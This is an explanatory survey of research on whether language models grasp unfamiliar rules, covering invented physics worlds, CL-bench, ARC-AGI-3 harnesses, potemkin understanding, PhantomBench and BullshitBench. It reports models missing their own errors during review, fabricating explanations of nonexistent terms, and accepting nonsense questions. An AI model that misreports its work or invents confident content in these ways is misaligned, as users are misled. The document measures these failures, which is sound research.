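With 15 trials, a pass rate is only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 64% for 6/15 and 0% to 20% for 0/15. But the difference between the worlds is probably real. If six passes fell at random among the 30 trials in the Aristotelian world and Decay World, all six would be in the same world only about 1.7% of the time.

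Comparisons between models are much weaker. GPT-5.5 scored 4/5 in the Aristotelian world, which is compatible with a true rate from 38% to 96%. Gemini scored 0/5, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%.

Zhang also did not test ordinary physics in the same four stages. Some trials might have failed under such strict scoring even with familiar laws. The newer benchmark *SciGame* (2026) pairs real worlds with counterfactual ones, which makes it easier to separate the effect of an unfamiliar law from the task's general difficulty.

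The LLM judges add more uncertainty. In the first audited round for each world, Zhang compared their verdicts with the human's where they disagreed about an answer's content.

| World | Disputed cases | Claude judge agreed with human | GPT judge agreed with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Neither judge was consistently better, so the better judge in one world could have been the worse one in the next. In 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts in Decay World, the GPT judge reported banned words that were not in the answer or flagged words that were not on the banned list. It agreed with the human in six of the 18 cases, so at least four of its correct verdicts had a faulty reason. The human checked only cases where the judges disagreed, so any mistake that both made would have remained in the results.

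The models were also poor at finding their own errors. In the review stage, they reported no earlier errors in 5 of the 6 F = mv trials that contained one (83%), 7 of 9 such Aristotelian trials (78%) and 10 of 15 such Decay World trials (67%). These counts exclude trials that failed only because the rules were poorly organised.

One reason may be that the reviewing model received its three earlier answers but, according to Zhang's description, not the original observations. It could check whether its predictions followed from its rules, but not easily whether the rules were right. The missing observations don't explain every missed error, because a model can find a rule that disappeared between the first and second stages just by comparing the two answers. Claude lost or distorted a rule between those stages in two F = mv trials, and reported no error in one of them.

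### Discovering laws by experiment

Zhang's models had to work with a fixed list of observations. In two related studies that Zhang cites, models could run their own experiments.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered 12 real laws to produce 108 new ones, for example by changing an exponent from 2 to 3, as in the cubic gravity described earlier. It placed each law in three settings of increasing complexity, for a total of 324 tasks. The model chooses values such as two masses and a distance, sees the resulting force, and eventually submits a formula. The score depends on the form of the law, not the exact values of its constants.

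A reasoning model can often recover an altered physical law if it can choose what to measure. GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found the right law in 75.9% of tasks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering. GPT-5's accuracy was 90.3% when the least altered laws were presented on their own, but 40.3% when the most altered laws were part of a complex system.

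Letting models run code helped the weaker ones, raising GPT-4.1 to 18.9%, but it could hinder stronger ones such as o4-mini, which fell from 47.8% to 45.1%. Zheng and colleagues found that capable models tended to start fitting formulas before they had explored enough.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) object that such laws keep much of the original laws' structure. Their 22 simulated worlds are stranger. Some contain invisible particles or an extra dimension, and in one the force between particles periodically reverses. To pass, a model must predict how new particles will move and explain the physics well enough to score at least 0.9 out of 1 from an LLM judge.

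Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five, compared with 21.7% and 36.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's predictions were more accurate overall, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a formula early and then adjusted the numbers in it, without revising its account of how the world worked.

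In Decay World the models had roughly the right idea but the wrong numbers. GPT-5.5 often had the opposite problem here, so a test of comprehension has to check both the idea and the numbers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also concludes that a law can fit new data well without being scientifically valid.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In these experiments, the model is told to look for a law, and Wiemann and colleagues also warn it that the physics may differ from ours. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed both hints. The study placed 12 models, several newer than those in Zhang's study, in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. The room had 15 versions, one with ordinary physics and 14 with one altered law each. A discovery counted only if the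 model stated the law correctly and its experiments supported everything in its report.

GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs with altered laws (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was realising that there was something to investigate. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns did not help, because the model stopped after about 40 turns with either limit.

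Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6-Astra's evidence was sound in 97.6% of runs, but it stated the law fully and correctly in only 19.0%. In one room, it reported that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but did not establish how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

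GPT-6-Astra did better in a room where a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each one was flipping between red and blue. The model worked out what each explanation implied for a case it had not yet seen, a collision between two red balls. Both would stay red if balls swap colours, and both would turn blue if they flip. It then made two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which fit the swapping explanation.

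Such checks are necessary because, across all the models, 36.1% of reports on the room with ordinary physics claimed a nonexistent altered law or gave an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5 made no such errors in three runs each.

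## Can models learn a new subject from a document or by exploring?

A textbook states the rules that models in the invented worlds had to work out from observations, so it ought to be easier to learn from. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the internet. They put a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences in the prompt, and asked models to translate between Kalamang and English. The models did much better with these materials than without them. Google's Gemini 1.5 later translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

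In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of a grammar book had helped models translate. Almost all of the improvement came from the book's example sentences and their translations, rather than from its explanations of the grammar. A conventional translation model trained on example sentences did about as well. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks that depend directly on grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed. So a good translation does not show that a model has learned the rules in the book, because the model may have pieced the translation together from similar sentences.

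### Five hundred unfamiliar documents

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, CL-bench. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and reach up to 65,000. The experts used three methods to find material that models had not learned in pre-training.

- They invented it. One context might contain the whole legal system of a fictional country, and another a programming language with its own syntax.
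- They altered something real, such as a historical event or a scientific definition.
- They chose something obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a new product.

In one task, the model is given the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command called "force_launch_override". Gemini 3 Pro detected that the documentation contains no such command and refused, as its instructions required. It also had to propose a safe alternative, but its proposal left out the compulsory airspace request and did not specify which drone to use or where to send it.

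To check that the material was new, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, and a model then solved less than 1% of the tasks. This check is weaker than it seems because an answer must also meet requirements that appear only in the context, so a model that already knew the subject would usually fail too. Some of the test material is also familiar. For example, one sample question for graders concerns the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*.

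When given the contexts, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows six of these models. The first two columns give the percentage of tasks solved, and the other three give the percentage of failed answers with each type of error. A failed answer can contain several types of error.

| Model | All tasks | Data and simulations | Ignored context | Misused context | Wrong format |
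|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 18.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 11.7 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 10.1 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 |

Better models generally ignored the context less often, though Gemini 3 Pro was an exception. Misusing the context, which means interpreting or applying it wrongly, is the error that most resembles a lack of comprehension. For all ten models, it occurred in 60% to 66% of failed answers. Better models had fewer failed answers, so they misused the context in slightly fewer tasks overall. GPT-5.1 did so in about 47% of all tasks and DeepSeek V3.2 in about 52%.

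Models did worst on the category of tasks with experimental data, observations or simulated environments, solving about 12% on average. Dou and colleagues conclude that working out a law from data is harder than applying a stated one. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, a higher rate than on the whole test. The low average came mostly from observational records and simulations. The category also has the longest contexts, and every model did worse as the input got longer.

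Even within one subject, the models' success depended on the kind of reasoning required. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying explicit legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. The models did much worse when they had to advise on a dispute by weighing evidence and deciding which principles applied. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on these tasks. Looking up a provision requires little more than matching the case to the right passage, so this result fits the suspicion that the Kalamang test raised.

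These ten models date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. MiniMax M3 later scored 20.5%, according to LLM Stats' *CL-bench*. On *CLBench-V*, a related test that adds figures, maps and web pages, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

### Reading an all-or-nothing score

The low scores on CL-bench are partly due to its strict marking. Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics, and an LLM judge checks the answer against each one. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in its description of the test, a task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of them. The average task has 16.6. If a model passed each rubric 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, the chance of passing them all would be

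0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

A score of 25% could therefore come from a model that gets nearly everything right.

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting passed 76.0% of the individual rubrics and solved 22.55% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent, a 76% pass rate would have meant solving only about 1% of tasks of average length. The errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks, so the results look more like those of a model that does some tasks perfectly and others badly than those of a model whose errors are spread evenly.

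When GPT-5.1 failed a task, it was usually on the right track but missed more than one rubric. It missed exactly one in only 281 of roughly 1,470 failed tasks, and the average was about five. These figures don't support Zhong and colleagues' description of most of the failures as near-misses.

The strict marking also magnifies mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.1, which human annotators found to be more than 90% accurate on a sample of 100 answers. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of satisfied rubrics, a perfect answer to an average task would have about a 15% chance of counting as a failure.

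### Why searching and checking did not help

Zhong and colleagues tried 12 existing methods for improving GPT-5.1's answers from a long document. Some retrieve or reorganise parts of the context, while others have the model reflect on its answer or check it against a list it has written itself. Most lowered the score compared with giving the model the whole context, and the best raised it by 0.78 percentage points. If models fail because they overlook something in a long document, software that finds the relevant passages should help more than this.

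Small differences between these methods mean little. Zhong and colleagues say they ran every method on the full benchmark, but most of the detailed percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 300, which suggests they used a sample of that size. The margin of error would then be nearly five points. Still, none of the 12 methods produced a large gain.

Their explanation is that a search tool looks for passages related to the question, while many requirements are somewhere else in the document. In their example, a user asks a model to record anomalies in a stream of events. The missing event number is easy to find, but the context also requires a warning with an exact name for any gap in the numbering, and an answer without that warning is wrong. Zhong and colleagues call such a requirement a local specification. They classified 55.4% of all rubrics as local specifications, 22.6% as content,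 and the rest as ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question alone, although 95.5% could be traced to the context or the task.

Models seem to have trouble with the subject itself as well as the form of the answer. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on content, passing 73.4% of the content rubrics and 76.7% of the specification rubrics. Most of the specifications are also about more than form. About 43% of them concern checks and unusual cases, as in the example of the missing event, where someone who understood an event-logging system would know when it has to give a warning. Only about 14% concern the answer's structure, exact wording or tone.

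Zhong and colleagues then tried a method of their own:

1. The model reads the task and context and lists the requirements that an answer must meet.
2. It writes an answer with this list in front of it.
3. It checks the answer against each item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever the check has found.

This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%. Most of the gain came from the first two steps, which alone reached 26.09%. The same two steps with a list from a different task reached only 19.80%, and general self-criticism with a similar amount of computation reached 22.67%, so the content of the list must have made the difference. The method included sample lists from other tasks, which could have taught the model what graders look for, but it still scored 26.67% without them.

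Even with this help, the model failed some rubrics, and 83% of those concerned requirements that its own list already covered at least partly. The model had written these requirements down but did not meet them, even after a round of checking. Models likewise represented the hidden grids internally without using them, but here the unused information was written in the context.

### Games with no instructions

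In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, a model has to discover the rules instead of reading them in a document. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that on each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. The model has to act, see what changes and form a theory of the game.

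The score rewards quick learning by comparing the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level the first time they played the game. To score 100%, a model must complete every level of every game in no more actions than this median. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. The table shows how quickly scores rose after that. Where a model has two scores, the second comes from a set-up that lets it keep its earlier reasoning.

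| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Adapted set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2 | – |

The last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's annual competition. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

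### What the set-up contributes

A harness is the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Both columns of the table use the same weights, so the whole difference comes from the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced overlong histories with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to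 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Both changes only let the model keep what it has found out, as a human player does without trying. They give it no information about a game, so it seems fair to credit the higher scores to the model when asking whether it can learn a new set of rules. The standard score is a narrower test because it also depends on whether the model can choose what to write down when it will later remember nothing else.

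The results for GPT-6 Astra support this reading. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but were all above 96% in the adapted one, even with reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, the model apparently spent most of its extra thinking recovering what it had already worked out.

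Other harnesses contribute more than memory. In Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, the model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached about 99% on the public games. Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% in a harness from Strands Agents. With Schema, people steered the model by giving it a method for finding rules, but the model still had to find the rules of each game.

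A small model can also do well if it keeps good records. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on one graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested guesses in short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. However, one of the selected entries used weights trained with reinforcement learning, so the records were not the only factor.

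However, more elaborate memory software isn't always better. *Continual Learning Bench* measures whether systems improve with experience in six fields, including database querying and forecasting disease outbreaks. Keeping earlier experience in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems. Agents often relied too much on what they had just seen or failed to apply what they had learned from one case to another.

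### How much do the games show about understanding?

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the main weakness of the Kalamang test because it gives models no solved examples to imitate. ARC Prize also keeps some of the games hidden so that models cannot memorise them. A model that completes a game has applied rules that were not in its prompt.

The results are also hard to explain as lucky trial and error. GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out how a game operates, it generally played about as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize had expected that models might solve the games but need far more exploration than people.

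Astra's notes partly show what it had worked out. In one game it invented a shorthand for the moving parts, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In the standard harness, the model carried only these notes and the record of recent moves from one turn to the next. If the notes had misdescribed the game, its later moves would probably have been worse. The notes are therefore better evidence that it understood the rules than an explanation written afterwards for a grader, which can be wrong without affecting its moves.

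ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It wrote a fourth program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This kind of checking is part of comprehension, and models largely did not do it when they reviewed their own answers about the invented physical worlds.

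The games are a limited test of whether a model can learn a new subject, though. ARC Prize builds them only from what it calls core knowledge, basic notions such as objects and how they move. Their rules therefore combine ideas a model already has in new ways, and none requires a new structure as relativity did for a nineteenth-century reader. A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar games, even though the test games are hidden. The model would still have to find each hidden game's rules, but it could use its training to predict what sort of rules they would be.

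The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models, including the two with the highest standard scores in the table, attempted tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None did them as well as Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The tests also differ in feedback. A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees the level number go up after a success, and soon sees something unexpected on the screen if its theory is wrong. CL-bench gives a model no such signal while it writes an answer. The simulated room with altered physical laws gave none either, and GPT-6 Astra stopped exploring it early and made few discoveries. The same model could learn unfamiliar rules very efficiently when a game gave it a reason to keep exploring.

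## Does a fluent explanation show that the model understands?

A good explanation is usually decent evidence that a person understands something, but it can be poor evidence that a model does. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o explained clearly and correctly what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. When it had to write in that scheme, its words did not rhyme, and it seemed to recognise this when asked about them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

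### Why a few questions are enough for people

Teachers trust exams even though they contain only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that takes any relevant piece of text and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. Nobody can compare *f* with *f*\* on every possible text. But let *H* be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions for which the following is true:

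if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

For example, a haiku in the schoolbook sense has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people get this wrong in only two ways. Some believe the middle line has eight syllables, and others believe any three-line poem is a haiku. Both groups would call a poem of five, eight and five syllables a haiku, so anyone who rejects that poem must understand the definition. The single question of whether that poem is a haiku is therefore a keystone set.

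A model might accept poems of five, seven and five syllables only if they start with a vowel. It would also reject the poem with eight syllables in the middle and so pass the test, but it would reject many real haikus too. No person makes this mistake, so nobody would have designed the test to catch it. Keystone questions are therefore a valid test for models if models misread concepts in the same ways people do, but a model that misreads a concept in its own way can get a perfect score without understanding it (a potemkin).

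The argument is sound, but it doesn't identify which questions are keystones for a real concept. Mancoridis and colleagues assume in their experiment that a correct definition is enough to show understanding. They did not test this assumption on people, and many pupils have recited definitions they could not use.

### From defining a concept to using it

The experiment covered 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each of the 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

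- Classify: decide whether a given text is an example of the concept.
- Generate: write an example that also meets some extra conditions.
- Edit: change a text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model failed after defining the concept correctly. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification to make 100% equivalent to guessing. Their overall classification rate of 55% means that 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. They did not double the rates for the other two tasks. The table gives both the published classification rate and the undoubled error rate, in percent.

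| Model | Classify (published) | Classify (errors) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 49 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 54 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3 | 57 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 66 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 55 | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Even without the doubling, the models made many mistakes about concepts they had just defined correctly. But some of these mistakes may have had little to do with the concepts. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To show that it could use this concept, a model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. In those cases a table with a repeated number would fail, although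 repetition has nothing to do with Pareto optimality. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude-3.5 passed every generation task on psychological biases. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory.

A different problem with classifying biases is that the answers depend on judgement. The texts were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. A model could disagree with the majority about whether this is "naive cynicism", the bias of assuming that other people have selfish motives, without misunderstanding the term. Game theory classifications have definite answers. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model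 of the seven, got 91% right in game theory and 59% right on biases. The seven models' average error rate was about 21% in game theory, 27% for literary techniques and 35% for biases.

The 21% figure is the most convincing evidence that a correct definition does not guarantee correct use. The further claim, that no human would make these mistakes, has less support. Mancoridis and colleagues selected examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the tasks to people who could define the concepts.

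They answer the objection that one definition is too little to count as a keystone. In a simulation, they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, then checked whether it could answer ten further questions correctly. The extra requirement helped only modestly. Ten correct answers is a strict standard, though, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time.

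All seven models are old now, but the gap has also appeared in somewhat newer ones, for instance in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested models in markets where sellers compete by choosing a location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the condition, but turned its description into correct action only once in 135 attempts. In one of the five conditions, GPT-5-mini described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 25.9% of cases each. The results still list a gap of 14.8% for this condition, apparently because the model described some strategies without carrying them out and carried out others without describing them.

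*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines the explicit-to-applied gap as a model's accuracy at identifying what someone believes or feels, minus its accuracy at using that to predict or judge what people do. A gap near zero may mean that the model is good at both or bad at both, so interpreting it requires the two accuracies as well. A positive gap is also ambiguous, because predicting or judging what people do takes knowledge of the situation that identifying their beliefs or feelings does not.

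### Does a model accept its own examples?

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it may have no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, each model then classified its own text as an example or a non-example.

These published error rates are also doubled, so GPT-4o's score of 0.64 means it contradicted itself 32% of the time. Claude-3.5 did so about 30% of the time, and slightly more than half the time in game theory. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time.

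But a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. The imaginary model that treats starting with a vowel as a rule of haiku would accept all its own haikus. A model can also write easy examples that it is sure to recognise later. Mancoridis and colleagues ran a harder test. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write new questions on the same concept. The model answered these, wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, and graded the answers in separate queries. In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they would be third cousins. When grading, it marked this answer wrong.

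Across the nine models, 31% of grades differed from the expected grade (62% as published). o3-mini (33%) and DeepSeek-R1 (25%), the two models most consistent about their own examples, did worse here than the two least consistent, GPT-4o (23%) and Claude-3.5 (18%). Mancoridis and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a grader can also miss a wrong answer. But the rate also includes careless slips in writing, answering or grading, so it mixes misunderstanding with unreliability.

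The idea that models can write better than they understand predates the term "potemkin". West and colleagues proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that a model trained to reproduce expert text can learn to do so without first understanding it, whereas people usually need the understanding first. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, testing both writing answers and choosing between given answers. On ten of the datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

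West and colleagues also questioned models about their own texts. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. In this experiment, the researchers assumed without testing that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

### Terms that nobody has ever used

A fluent explanation of a real concept may or may not come from understanding. An empty concept has nothing to understand, so a model's explanation of one shows how fluent it can be without understanding.

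For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" with "macromolecule" and substituted the result for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded every term that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Then they asked models whether a term exists, what it means, and when or where it originated. For each answer, an LLM judge decided whether the model had declined to supply the information. The table shows how often some of the 23 models failed to decline on a subset of about 1,000 terms.

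| Model | Asked whether the term exists (%) | Asked what it means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2.4 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 |

The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked whether these terms exist, Gemini 3.6 Flash usually said no, but when asked what they mean, it explained about four in ten. The model evidently had some sign that the terms were unfamiliar, but did not use it when the question assumed they existed. Part of the difference may arise because asking whether a term "actually" exists invites a no.

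Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B explained about twice as many invented terms as the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, fabricated answers about invented medical terms in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. A legal model did worse than its general counterpart, fabricating answers in 90% of cases compared with 64%.

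### How much an explanation is worth

Bayes' rule turns these rates into a measure of evidence. Suppose someone wonders whether a model grasps a technical term and asks what it means. If the model gives a fluent explanation, then

odds after = odds before × p(explains | grasps) / p(explains | does not grasp)

The numerator of the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1, and the rate of fluent explanations for invented terms estimates the denominator. If a model explained invented terms as often as real ones, the ratio would be exactly 1 and a fluent explanation would be no evidence of understanding, however expert it sounded. For Gemma 3 12B, a fluent explanation multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.873, or about 1.15, so someone who began at 50% should end at no more than 53%. The ratio is at most 2.4 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 11 for Qwen 3 8B, which would raise 50% to at most 71% and 92%, respectively.

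The estimate assumes that a model treats invented terms much as it treats real terms it doesn't understand. Jung and Gonen found some support for this. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question, the rate at which models declined for invented terms correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real terms, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones.

The calculation also covers only fluency. A reader who can check the explanation against a textbook has much better evidence, though a correct definition doesn't show that the model can use the concept.

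The same formula explains why declining to explain an empty term is some evidence in a model's favour. Declining makes the model's explanations of other terms more informative, but only if the model is selective. A model that declined every term would never be fooled, but it would be useless. Although Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were among the best at declining invented terms, they also declined real, common terms relatively often, so their true ratios must be lower than the maximum.

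A model may also reject a concept because it is unfamiliar, not because the model understands what is wrong with it. It can reject "entermolecule chemistry" just by detecting that it has never met the phrase. This test doesn't work for concepts introduced in a prompt, because all of them are new. The model should accept a rule that gravity weakens with the cube of distance and work out the consequences, but it should object to the "tonal depth" of a contract. To do both, it has to examine what each definition implies.

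### Nonsense made of real words

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, comes closer to this because its questions combine real terms in ways that make no sense. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one that asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly profit is due to the font thickness on its invoices and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. The words are all familiar, so a model has to notice that the supposed causes have nothing to do with the effect.

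The second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three LLM judges sort each answer into clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. The table shows the rate of clear pushback for some of the models in the published results of Arena, a platform that compares AI models.

| Model | Clear pushback (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78 |
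| Grok 4.20 (several agents) | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 |
| o3 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 |

In May 2026, Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* page added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly pushed back on 34 questions and partly on 39. None of these models is among the strongest today, but the trend over time is clear for some developers. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the last months of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time.

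More reasoning did not reliably help, and for several families of models it reduced pushback. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it gets, so the model puts the extra effort into constructing an answer. One exception is GPT-OSS 20B, which explained fewer of the invented terms in PhantomBench at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. The differences between developers suggest that specific training matters more than size or reasoning. This makes pushback weaker evidence of comprehension, because training could also teach a model to be suspicious of questions in general. BullshitBench reports results only for nonsense questions, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

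The grading can also be too harsh. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* describes a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of paragraphs in a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this is not a standard legal term, but that one could define it as the degree to which a paragraph requires good faith, prudence and loyalty from the board. It then built a scoring system on that definition. All three judges gave the response zero, which hides the fact that the model detected the empty term. Openly defining an undefined term is reasonable, though any scores based on that definition would deserve suspicion.

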